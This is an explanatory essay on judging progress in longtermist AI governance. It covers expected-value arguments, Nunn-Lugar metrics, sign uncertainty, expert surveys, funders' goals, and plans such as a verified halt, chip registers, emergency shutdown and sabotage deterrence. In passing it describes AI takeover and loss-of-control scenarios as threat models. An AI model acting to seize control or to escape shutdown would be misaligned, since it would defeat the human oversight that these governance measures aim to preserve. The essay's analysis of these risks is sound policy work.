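# Milestones and indicators for judging progress in longtermist AI governance

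## What longtermist AI governance is and why its progress is hard to see

Longtermist AI governance is work on the rules, institutions and habits that shape artificial intelligence, motivated by concern for the far future. People who do this work think that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that how this change goes could determine humanity's prospects for a very long time. They won't see the long-term outcome in time to learn from it, so they have to judge their work by earlier signs, such as a new law or a changed practice inside a company. These signs range from informative to nearly useless as evidence of whether the work is succeeding.

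### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration in deciding what to do now. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger version, in which far-future impact is the most important feature of what people do today. "Far" can mean anything more than a century away.

The first concerns the size of the future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years that Earth will stay habitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected number of future people is still a hundred trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive now. Greaves and MacAskill treat a hundred trillion as their most restricted estimate. They think any reasonable figure is at least 10²⁴, because even small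 chances of space settlement or of conscious digital beings account for most of the expected number.

The second premise is the moral claim that an effect's importance does not depend on when it happens. Pain a hundred years from now counts as much as pain ten years from now. Economists say that people who give effects less weight just because they happen later have a positive rate of pure time preference, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument.

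The third premise is that people today have some predictable influence over the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that the effects of any action fade over centuries by pointing to persistent states, which are conditions that last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and permanent control of the world by an AI system, or by a dictator who uses one, would be another. An action that shifts the odds between a better and a worse persistent state therefore has a lasting effect.

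Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. On the restricted estimate of future people, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. Antimalarial bednets, their benchmark for near-term good, save about 0.025 lives per $100. Evaluators have fairly hard evidence on bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none exists for work on AI safety. They calculate that if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and the $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets save. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but note that this is contentious.

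The two answers differ by a factor of 100,000 only because they make different assumptions about how large the risk is and how much of it a given effort removes. Nobody has measured either quantity. Milestones and indicators are mostly attempts to learn about the second.

Even on the more favourable figures, the billion dollars buys only a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Thornley reports in *Summary* that Greaves and MacAskill see fanaticism, the charge that their view chases tiny chances of enormous payoffs, as one of the most pressing objections to it. Longtermists also disagree about how much the argument establishes. Greaves and Tarsney hold in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism.

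### Transformative AI and its governance

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Luke Muehlhauser used this definition in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of the field. The definition concerns effects, so it does not require human-like abilities. In Muehlhauser's worst-case example, a few narrow systems that automate nuclear command in the United States and Russia cause a large-scale war by mistake. Greaves and MacAskill use a different threshold, artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

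Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They propose that any transformative change must at least be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. If transformative AI is defined by its effects, people tracking progress can't confirm that AI has become transformative until those effects have begun to arrive.

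AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It involves companies and standards bodies as well as governments. Muehlhauser uses "longtermist AI governance" for the research, practice, advocacy and training in this field that are motivated by longtermism. As far as he knows, the term comes from Allan Dafoe, a researcher who received Open Philanthropy funding for his work at Yale and Oxford. Only the motive distinguishes longtermist work from the rest of the field, so a longtermist might write a testing standard with someone who has never heard of longtermism. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund both people if the work seemed likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI.

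### What the motive changes about progress

One policy might replace part of the wages of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Another might require developers to safety-test their most capable models before release. If the second policy lowered the chance of human extinction this century from 1% to 0.99%, that reduction would be worth ten billion lives in expectation, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

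An economist can check the wage policy within a few years by measuring whether displaced workers in regions with the scheme keep more of their income, and find new jobs sooner, than similar workers elsewhere. If the figures do not improve, the government can amend the scheme and try again.

Employment figures can help show whether a jobs policy worked, but there is no comparable measure for a policy that requires safety tests to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Suppose the policy lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. Humanity will probably survive with or without it, so people would learn very little about the policy from having survived. They can learn more by checking earlier whether dangerous models fail the test and whether developers then hold those models back. Even if both happen, this counts as progress only if the test detects what could actually lead to extinction.

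A longtermist might still care about the wage policy. Greaves and colleagues think that short-term effects matter mainly because they lead to long-term ones. If mass unemployment would bring a reckless government to power just as transformative AI arrived, softening job losses could lower long-run risk. The longtermist would then look for evidence of more stable politics and treat workers' incomes as a means to that.

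The two motives can also justify the same work, because transformative AI may come within the lives of people alive today. If Greaves and MacAskill's calculation counts today's eight billion people instead of the hundred trillion future ones, the same billion dollars saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of the bednet figure. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the range they report from expert judgment, the result is 0.08 lives per $100, which is higher than the bednet figure. This rough arithmetic assumes that the catastrophe comes soon and kills everybody, and it uses their guess about what a billion dollars buys. But it suggests that somebody who cares only about the present generation could reasonably back the same safety test. That conclusion depends heavily on how soon transformative AI will arrive, and people's AI timelines, their probability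 distributions over the date, vary widely.

Longtermism and concern for the present generation also differ over harms that leave people alive. If a regime used AI to make itself permanent, the present generation would suffer for some decades, but a longtermist counts the harm for as long as the regime lasts.

### From money to lower risk

Evaluators often describe a programme as a chain. Inputs, such as money and staff, produce outputs, such as papers and briefings. Outputs may lead to outcomes, such as new rules or changed conduct by companies and officials. If the reasoning behind the programme is right, the outcomes lead to the impact, which in AI governance is a lower risk of catastrophe.

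Open Philanthropy begins its account of its grants with a case that had inputs, outputs, an outcome and a hoped-for impact. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force (the input). Ash Carter and others wrote a report on controlling the Soviet arsenal and presented it to the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar (the outputs). The senators, whose staff already had a similar plan, introduced the law that created the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program (usually called Nunn-Lugar). The program provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states dismantle and secure their weapons (the outcome). The hoped-for impact was a smaller chance that a weapon would reach terrorists or a hostile state.

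Inputs are the easiest part of the chain to measure. Greaves and MacAskill put Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety and policy at under $30 million when they wrote. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion on track for 2026, across technical safety, security and field-building. These figures cover different categories from the earlier one, and totals vary even for a single year. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million from the same funder in 2025, and warns that some money may appear under two funders at once. Still, spending has clearly grown many times over. That growth is compatible with a large fall in risk, no fall, or even a rise, since many goals in this field have sign uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows whether reaching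 them would make the long run better or worse. Coefficient Giving stresses that its ultimate goal is not to move money.

Further along the chain, people need more exact terms for what they seek. One example of an intermediate goal is having independent experts test the most capable AI models before release. This is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI" (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) but less specific than any one project.

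- **Milestone:** a described state of the world that marks the goal as reached, wholly or in part. One example is a law in force that forbids release until outside testers have reported.
- **Indicator:** a quantity or observation that someone tracks over time to see movement towards or away from the milestone. The yearly share of new models that outside testers had for at least a month before release would do.
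- **Proof point:** an observation that is much more likely if the governance work is succeeding than if it is not. A developer that delays a profitable model because the testers found a dangerous fault supplies one. A press release in praise of independent testing does not, because a company that plans to ignore the testers can publish one too.

The share of models tested could reach 100% even if the testers had poor access and found nothing. *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), a National Academy of Sciences review of the Nunn-Lugar programme's own measures, distinguishes direct metrics from proxies. A direct metric measures the objective itself, as a count of dismantled missiles does when the objective is to dismantle missiles. A proxy stands in for something that nobody can measure directly or in time, as cholesterol does for the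 risk of heart disease, and it usually captures only part of the objective. In AI governance, nearly every available indicator of risk is a proxy.

### What Nunn-Lugar could count

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the Pentagon's part of the programme, kept a public tally. These rows come from its last edition, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles.

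| Measure | Stock around 1994 | Reduction by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82.2% |
| ICBMs destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 71.9% |
| ICBM silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76.4% |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 82.5% |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 | 100% |

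Each row has a starting stock, a running count and a target, and the feedback came quickly. In January 2005, Lugar (2005) announced in *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004* that the programme had deactivated 312 warheads in 2004 and 6,564 since 1991. Anyone who thought 312 was too few could ask why while there was still time to speed up the work.

The headline warhead figure is an upper limit based on the number of missiles destroyed. DTRA explains that it destroyed missiles, "thereby deactivating up to 7,616 associated warheads". Open Philanthropy overstates this when it describes the warheads as dismantled or eliminated. No row measures impact either. Metrics cannot measure something that does not happen, as the National Academy of Sciences committee points out, and nobody can show that a particular action prevented an attack. The tally's advantage was that its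 outcomes had a direct physical link to impact, because nobody can launch or steal a missile that no longer exists.

The programme lost this advantage when it began building up other countries' laboratories, disease surveillance and border controls. Officials could count equipment and training sessions, but the counts did not show that anyone worked differently afterwards. The National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that such a programme can accomplish everything that is easy to measure and still fail. It also considered controlled trials impractical because there were too few projects for meaningful control groups and the political conditions kept changing. Gains of this kind can also be lost. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022), Russia in 2014 seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had upgraded.

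AI governance looks much more like this later work than like the missile count. It produces rules, skills and working relationships, which a government can repeal or a company can neglect. Open Philanthropy uses Nunn-Lugar only as proof that governing a technology can have a large effect, and does not claim that AI risks resemble those of stray nuclear weapons.

Good proxies can recover some of the lost information. The National Academy of Sciences committee cites a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, roughly 20% of whom said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Western assistance significantly reduced that willingness. The scientists chose whether to take part and may not have answered candidly, but the survey still gave some evidence about an event that everyone hoped would never occur, by comparing scientists who received help with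 those who did not.

The transition to transformative AI happens only once, so we cannot compare its outcome with what the same technology would have led to without governance work. Even a good outcome would not show that the work had helped, since humanity might simply have been lucky. The result may also come too late to be useful. The National Academy of Sciences committee defines a lagging indicator as one that becomes available after an activity, when managers can correct only later activities. After extinction, or under a regime that nobody can remove, there would be no later activities to correct.

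## Intermediate goals and whether reaching them helps

People in AI governance have proposed dozens of intermediate goals, such as independent testing of new models. In 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked specialists about 53 of them. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* uses the term for "any goal for reducing extreme AI risk" at roughly this level of detail, which it illustrates with two examples from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa.

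Reaching a milestone in AI governance does not by itself show progress, because people in the field worry that achieving many of their own goals could leave the world worse off. By contrast, a vaccine programme can fail because the vaccine doesn't work or because clinics can't afford it, but hardly anyone worries that a cheap, effective malaria vaccine would do more harm than good.

### Sign uncertainty

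Open Philanthropy gave two examples of the problem in 2020. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI development might raise economic growth and so make politics less zero-sum, but it would also leave less time to build and test safeguards. In both cases, the funder was unsure whether it could bring about the change and whether it should want to.

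Suppose that reaching a goal has a 60% chance of making the long run better by 10 units and a 40% chance of making it worse by 10. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the 40% chance of harm were instead a 40% chance of no effect, the expected value would be 6, so the possibility of harm removes two thirds of the value.

If researchers could find out whether reaching the goal would help or do harm before anyone campaigned for it, the funder would go ahead in the 60% of cases where the goal is good and gain 10. In the other 40%, it would drop the goal and lose nothing. The expected value would rise from 2 to 6, so the research is worth up to 4, twice the expected value of campaigning straight away.

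Research is worth the full 4 only if it is never wrong. If a study identifies the sign correctly 80% of the time, acting on its advice is worth 4 in expectation, which is only 2 more than going ahead without it. At 60% accuracy the study adds nothing, because the funder would do just as well by ignoring it and going ahead. So research into which goals are good has to be quite reliable before it is worth funding.

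Open Philanthropy gave a similar example in dollars. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected benefit of 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, or one per $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it may no longer do enough good per dollar to justify making it. Open Philanthropy practises what it calls hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures to get a few large successes. This approach works much better when failed grants achieve nothing than when they backfire. The funder encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in its grants for technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

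This helps explain why Open Philanthropy leaned towards research and training. Research can show whether reaching a goal would help or do harm. Scholarships, career advice and professional networks produce people who can work for whichever goals turn out to be good, so these grants keep much of their value when the funder changes its mind. A law passed through campaigning is harder to undo. Open Philanthropy did fund advocacy for a few aims it had come to trust, including greater awareness of how hard it is to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems (strong grounds for confidence that they are safe and secure). But in 2020 it had no concrete list of good goals, because its expectations about their indirect effects kept changing.

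Training people doesn't avoid the problem completely, because they will eventually push for something, and if they choose a harmful goal, the training will have helped them reach it. Waiting for research is also risky, because the chance to pass a useful law may not last.

### Three bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance. In 2021 Muehlhauser, who led this work, attributed the difficulty to three bottlenecks.

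The first was a shortage of people. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist. He based this on the size of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It had roughly 6,500 active members, and 40% of survey respondents ranked the long-term future as their top cause. Far fewer had the skills and experience for AI governance, so the vast majority of the grants supported people outside longtermism.

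That might not have been a problem if Open Philanthropy had known what it wanted these people to achieve, but a lack of clear goals was its second bottleneck. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, whether anyone could robustly align a broadly superhuman system built with methods like today's, and which routes to catastrophe were most likely. Muehlhauser thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more opinions. Open Philanthropy did not require a consensus before spending money, but he took the disagreement as a sign that evidence could not easily settle these questions.

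The natural remedy was to pay for research on the goals themselves, but this ran into the third bottleneck. Open Philanthropy found it hard to define projects that people outside longtermism could take on and that would still answer a longtermist's question. Occasionally this was because the details were too dangerous to share. More often it was because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they have in mind. An economist studying chip subsidies, for example, might reasonably stop at their effect on jobs and output over ten years, when the longtermist wants to know whether they bring transformative AI closer. The research therefore fell back on longtermists, and there were too few of them.

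Muehlhauser had warned that several people had tried to clarify the goals and found it very hard. But one of his readers, who had supported governments in long-term decisions, thought that almost nobody had tried and that the work was reasonably tractable. The reader expected a serious attempt to leave traces, such as published lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises and attempts to build a consensus, and had seen very little of this. Staff at several research groups had also told the reader that nobody was doing this work.

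The reader also suggested the goal of ensuring that people with influence over AI governance are well equipped to make good decisions when they need to. This goal leads to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems. The reader would have been surprised if longtermists who looked into it had rejected it.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. He also denied there was a consensus on making governments generally smarter about AI. Some veterans thought this could do harm, while others doubted it would matter much.

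These are separate doubts. The second matters because a goal certain to bring 1 unit of benefit has no sign uncertainty, yet is worth less than the 60:40 goal, whose expected value is 2. If the goals everybody trusts are mostly small, the field can't solve its problem by pursuing only those. The reader's goal isn't clearly safe either, since an official who understands AI well might use that knowledge to win an arms race. The reader partly anticipated this, and answered Muehlhauser that governments also need good incentives and the freedom to act.

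### The argument from cluelessness

Philosophers have a more general version of this worry. The consequences of any act continue through all later time, and nobody can foresee most of them. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether we can have even the faintest idea which of two acts is better. She imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes where both people are later that day, so they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does, and all that follows from it, then depends partly on the decision to stop.

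These distant effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose that each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the number of effects, so after 10,000 effects the total is typically about 100 units above or below zero. That can easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road.

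Decisions, however, depend on expected value, and Greaves thinks the old lady poses no problem there. We have no reason to think that helping her makes some distant disaster more likely rather than less. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out, and we can decide by the foreseeable benefit alone. This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when the evidence favours none of them.

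The principle leads to paradoxes. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could put the chance of red at one half, by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or at one tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves argues that indifference is still much less troublesome than its critics suppose in what she calls simple cases, such as the old lady's.

Greaves takes what she calls complex cluelessness more seriously. In these cases, people have specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and quite different reasons to expect bad ones, and they can't tell how to weigh them. Tighter AI regulation, for example, may make developers more careful, but it may also move development to less careful countries. These effects work through different mechanisms and could differ greatly in size, so there is no symmetry to make them cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*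 (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a worse problem than she believes.

The orthodox reply is that people should act on the probability that best fits their evidence, even if they have little confidence in it. On this view, complex cluelessness is just severe uncertainty, which the arithmetic for sign uncertainty already covers. This view has some merit because doing nothing also has effects that nobody can foresee, and a funder that refuses to estimate them still has to decide what to do with its money.

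But the number may be close to arbitrary. If the evidence is compatible with any probability of success from 40% to 70%, the goal in the earlier example is worth anything from −2 to +4, and writing down 60% hides that. Some philosophers would keep the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one. Under a permissive decision rule, the funder could then reasonably pursue the goal or not. Research could still help by raising the bottom of the range above 50%, because the goal would then have positive expected value on every estimate.

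### Asking the specialists

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey to reduce this uncertainty. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 responded. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 goals, and they could suggest others. The survey also covered the size of the existential risk from AI, when transformative AI will arrive, and each person's theory of victory. A theory of victory is a high-level plan for how humanity could come through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good outcomes. Including these questions was sensible, since two people may disagree about a goal only because they expect transformative AI at different times.

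Rethink Priorities at first shared its summary of the answers only with people who requested access, and asked them to follow a policy on sharing it further. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but it kept the policy.

The published details of the survey give some reason for caution. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and the respondents came from a small community whose members read much of the same work. A question about funding also mixes several judgments. Someone might welcome funding for a goal because reaching it would help a great deal, or because the goal is cheap and neglected.

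One critic, in an online discussion of AI strategy, rejected surveys altogether as a way to find good goals. The critic thought that finding them requires reasoning carefully backwards from an end state, such as humanity surviving AI. Researchers would identify the main barriers, look widely for options and ask others to attack their ideas, in order to discover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody had noticed. But the critic accepted that a survey can create common knowledge of what people in a field believe.

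Agreement among specialists doesn't make a goal good, and reasoning backwards is a better way to find goals that are missing from everybody's list. But people who differ about how AI could cause a catastrophe will still arrive at different goals, because they will identify different barriers. Muehlhauser's experience with private attempts suggests that they may not persuade each other.

Experts seem to agree more readily about particular safety practices. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from universities, civil society and the laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence about 50 practices that the laboratories could adopt. A majority somewhat or strongly agreed with all but one of them. The experts overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before deployment, third-party audits of models and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack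 a system to find its faults.

This is compatible with the disagreement Muehlhauser described. An expert can think that every laboratory should assess its models for danger and still be unsure whether a law requiring it in one country would reduce global risk. But it suggests that the lack of consensus reported in 2021 applies mostly to large strategic questions, and much less to what a careful developer should do.

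### The goals that funders came to back

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was willing to name some policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk in expectation, and he listed them in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). Several apply to frontier models, which he defines as models above some threshold of general capability or of the computing power used to train them.

| Policy idea | What it would do |
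|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Limit the spread of the models that probably pose the greatest risk |
| Security features on advanced chips | Help to verify compliance, limit use or shut chips down in an emergency |
| Tracking of advanced chips and licences for large clusters | Show the government where developers could train dangerous models |
| Licences to develop frontier models | Give the government sight of risky projects and more control over their spread |
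| Information security rules | Protect frontier models from theft, including during training |
| Testing and evaluation rules | Require strict safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor |
| Funding for selected safety research | Support work on alignment, on evaluation and on understanding how models work internally |
| Funding for defensive security research | Make it harder for dangerous models to leak |
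| A narrow exemption from antitrust law | Let developers cooperate on safety and security |
| Incident reporting | Help regulators to track harms and close calls |
| Clearer liability for harm | Give developers a reason to invest in safety |
| Means of rapid shutdown | Let someone stop a large cluster or training run in an emergency |

Muehlhauser warned that no idea on the list had received enough scrutiny or was ready for immediate implementation, and that each could prove harmful on balance in many ways. Even the research funding might advance AI capabilities faster than safety methods if the government defined the topics badly. Muehlhauser also disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares.

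These measures depend on each other. Without a way to track chips, a developer could avoid the other rules by training on undeclared hardware. The government would also struggle to enforce security rules if it didn't license frontier models. A law that created only one of these measures might look like a complete milestone but reduce risk very little.

Many of the measures would let a government see what developers are doing and intervene later. Muehlhauser thinks the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period matters more than slowing it now. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down today could still all want that ability. But whether it would do more good than harm is also uncertain, because a government that can find and switch off every large cluster could use the same power to entrench itself.

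One group of policies he left out was what he called "US boosting", such as subsidies for chip factories or public money for AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured these policies. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said that more analysis could change his mind again. In the earlier example, if the chance that a goal helps falls from 55% to 45%, its value moves from +1 to −1. A revision that small would turn a new chip subsidy from a sign of progress into a setback. He was also unsure about high-skill immigration. It moves talented people instead of creating more of them, but they might advance AI faster in the United States than elsewhere.

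Muehlhauser also omitted new multilateral agreements. He believed the world needed global regulation but hadn't seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought it more promising for the United States to adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to join.

The latest call for AI governance proposals from Muehlhauser's employer covers more ground. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* set out six subject areas, which amount to a list of goals that a large funder now backs:

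- **Technical AI governance:** tools that make rules workable, such as model evaluations, ways to govern computing power and better security for models.
- **Policy development:** government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and implement them.
- **Frontier company policy:** practices that leading developers could adopt voluntarily or under law, including third-party audits and commitments to act if a model crosses a danger line.
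- **International AI governance:** routes to effective multilateral governance and better cooperation between the most important states.
- **Law:** legal frameworks for AI, including answers to questions about liability and antitrust.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** a better understanding of how transformative AI might arrive and what could go wrong.

Much of the 2023 list reappears here, but in five of the six areas the call asked people to develop and vet proposals, which falls well short of campaigning for them. The list now includes international governance as a search for workable paths, which is consistent with Muehlhauser's earlier doubts about the existing ones. The sixth area covers research into the strategic questions that divided the veterans in 2021. Applicants also had to identify how their projects might do harm. The funder seems confident about which subjects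 matter but much less confident about which measures to favor.

Coefficient Giving no longer has trouble finding applicants. In October 2024 it reported receiving more strong applications than its staff could keep up with, and it raised the standard for applications to advance. It closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved more staff time to looking for important gaps itself. It expects to open further calls but has not decided when. In its 2026 account of its growth in AI safety and biosecurity, it described staff time as the main limit on its impact. The shortage of people that Muehlhauser described has therefore eased, or at least changed.

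The range of goals may widen further. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced a new name for its AI programme, Navigating Transformative AI. The vast majority of the programme's funding still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk, but the funder thought some of the most promising opportunities might lie in securing AI's largest benefits. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney, co-founder of a think tank that works to speed up scientific and technological progress, in charge of US AI policy, while Muehlhauser's team shifted to a more international focus. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney described philanthropy's role as building capable institutions, with well-vetted ideas ready to use and thoughtful people there to debate the trade-offs. This is very close to the goal that Muehlhauser's reader proposed in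 2021, which some veterans doubted at the time would be decisive.

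## Theories of victory and the milestones each implies

An intermediate goal is worth pursuing only if it leads to a good outcome, and a theory of victory describes that outcome. Someone who hopes for a worldwide halt on dangerous AI will look for different milestones from someone who hopes for an American lead, and they may disagree about whether a given event is progress.

In his literature review *Advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas treats a theory of victory as one part of what he calls a strategic perspective. Such a perspective combines assumptions about the technical and political situation, a rough story of how the problem gets solved, historical analogies, and a set of intermediate goals with near-term actions that serve them. The assumptions concern "strategic parameters", such as how hard alignment is, who will probably build advanced AI first, and when rules are likely to work.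 People who disagree about these parameters tend to make different plans. Maas thinks the field might do well with several perspectives at once, provided that people pursuing one don't badly damage the work of people pursuing another.

### Working backwards from a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and favour an internationally coordinated halt.

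Their case for it has all the parts of a strategic perspective. They assume that dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s and that alignment may take decades. In their scenario, governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, and use it once they have the political will. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. They admit that neither analogy fits well, because AI will probably be extremely useful until it has to stop.

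To find the milestones, we can start from the end state and ask at each step what must already be true:

1. Frontier development has stopped everywhere, and it stays stopped until researchers have good grounds for thinking it can resume without catastrophe.
2. This requires both the United States and China to stop. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause alone for a while if it had a large lead, but other countries would eventually catch up.
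3. Neither government is likely to stay stopped unless it can check on the other. They need an agreed list of forbidden activities and a way to verify compliance.
4. Inspectors need something they can count. Advanced chips are the best candidate, because training a frontier model takes many of them, large numbers are detectable, and only a few companies can make them.
5. Inspectors can't count chips unless they know where to look. Each government therefore needs a register of large data centres and the legal power to enter them and shut them down.
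6. Governments will create these powers only if their leaders take the risk seriously. Barnett and Scher call this kind of buy-in the most difficult hurdle.

The list, read from the bottom up, gives the milestones in roughly the order the world would reach them. It also shows which ones matter most. Suppose the chance of convincing leaders is 20%, and the chances of achieving the register, the inspections and the treaty are 90%, 60% and 50%, each if the earlier steps succeed. The overall chance of a halt is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 5.4%. Convincing the leaders would raise this to 27%. Completing the register after that would raise it only to 30%, because the register was already likely.

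Some of these milestones can also become less useful over time. Suppose that a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today, that better algorithms halve the number every year, and that the register covers clusters of 10,000 chips or more. After three years the run needs 12,500 chips and inspectors can still find it, but after four years it needs only 6,250 and they can't, even if the register is still complete. So the register is a good milestone only if governments keep lowering its threshold. Barnett and Scher warn about this fall in the number of chips needed, and also about countries that learn to make their own advanced chips.

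### Four plans and a slowdown

Barnett and Scher compare the halt with a US national project, light-touch regulation and deterrence by threat of sabotage. They rate how much of each major risk remains under each plan, including the risk of "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
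|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who already favour the halt. The ratings also describe conditions once each plan is in place. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving each plan separately, and that difficulty could change the ranking. Suppose a halt would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, but an attempt at one succeeds only 20% of the time and otherwise leaves the world with light-touch regulation and a 40% risk. The attempt then carries a 33% risk (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40%). A less ambitious plan that reliably brought the risk down to 30% would be better.

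The halt requires ways to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, and ideally chips with built-in controls. Ending it safely also requires a much more mature science of alignment. As Barnett and Scher acknowledge, the halt is not a complete strategy, because it provides time without settling what comes afterwards.

In the **US national project**, the government takes charge of frontier development and races to build artificial superintelligence. The end state is a system that does what its developers intended, which the United States could use to shut down competing projects and perhaps lead an international regime of its own design. Getting there depends on automating AI research, aligning systems that improve very quickly, and securing the project against foreign spies. Barnett and Scher discuss the plan mainly because others promote it. They think it would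 take something close to a miracle for the resulting superintelligence to be aligned.

Under **light-touch regulation**, which is roughly what the world has now, companies lead and governments intervene little. Barnett and Scher haven't seen a credible account of how this could remain stable, since governments will want more control once AI can help to make weapons of mass destruction. The best end state its supporters can offer is probably a world in which defences stay ahead of attacks. Reaching it through this approach, called defensive acceleration, needs fast progress in areas such as cyber defence and the detection of new pathogens. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

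Under the **threat of sabotage**, the United States and China each stand ready to disrupt any AI project they consider dangerous. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a similar idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The end state is a lasting standoff in which the threat keeps both countries below some danger line. The standoff holds only if each country can notice and disrupt a rival's project before the rival gains a decisive advantage. If noticing takes three months and sabotage takes two, a rival that needs a year is deterred. If better algorithms cut the year to four months, the rival can win before anyone stops it. The plan therefore depends on surveillance and sabotage methods that keep up with AI, and on AI projects staying large enough to detect.

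Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a **coordinated slowdown** in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The news agency ANI reported that the proposal has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The implied end state is a world that keeps developing AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. This requires tests that can show whether safety is keeping up.

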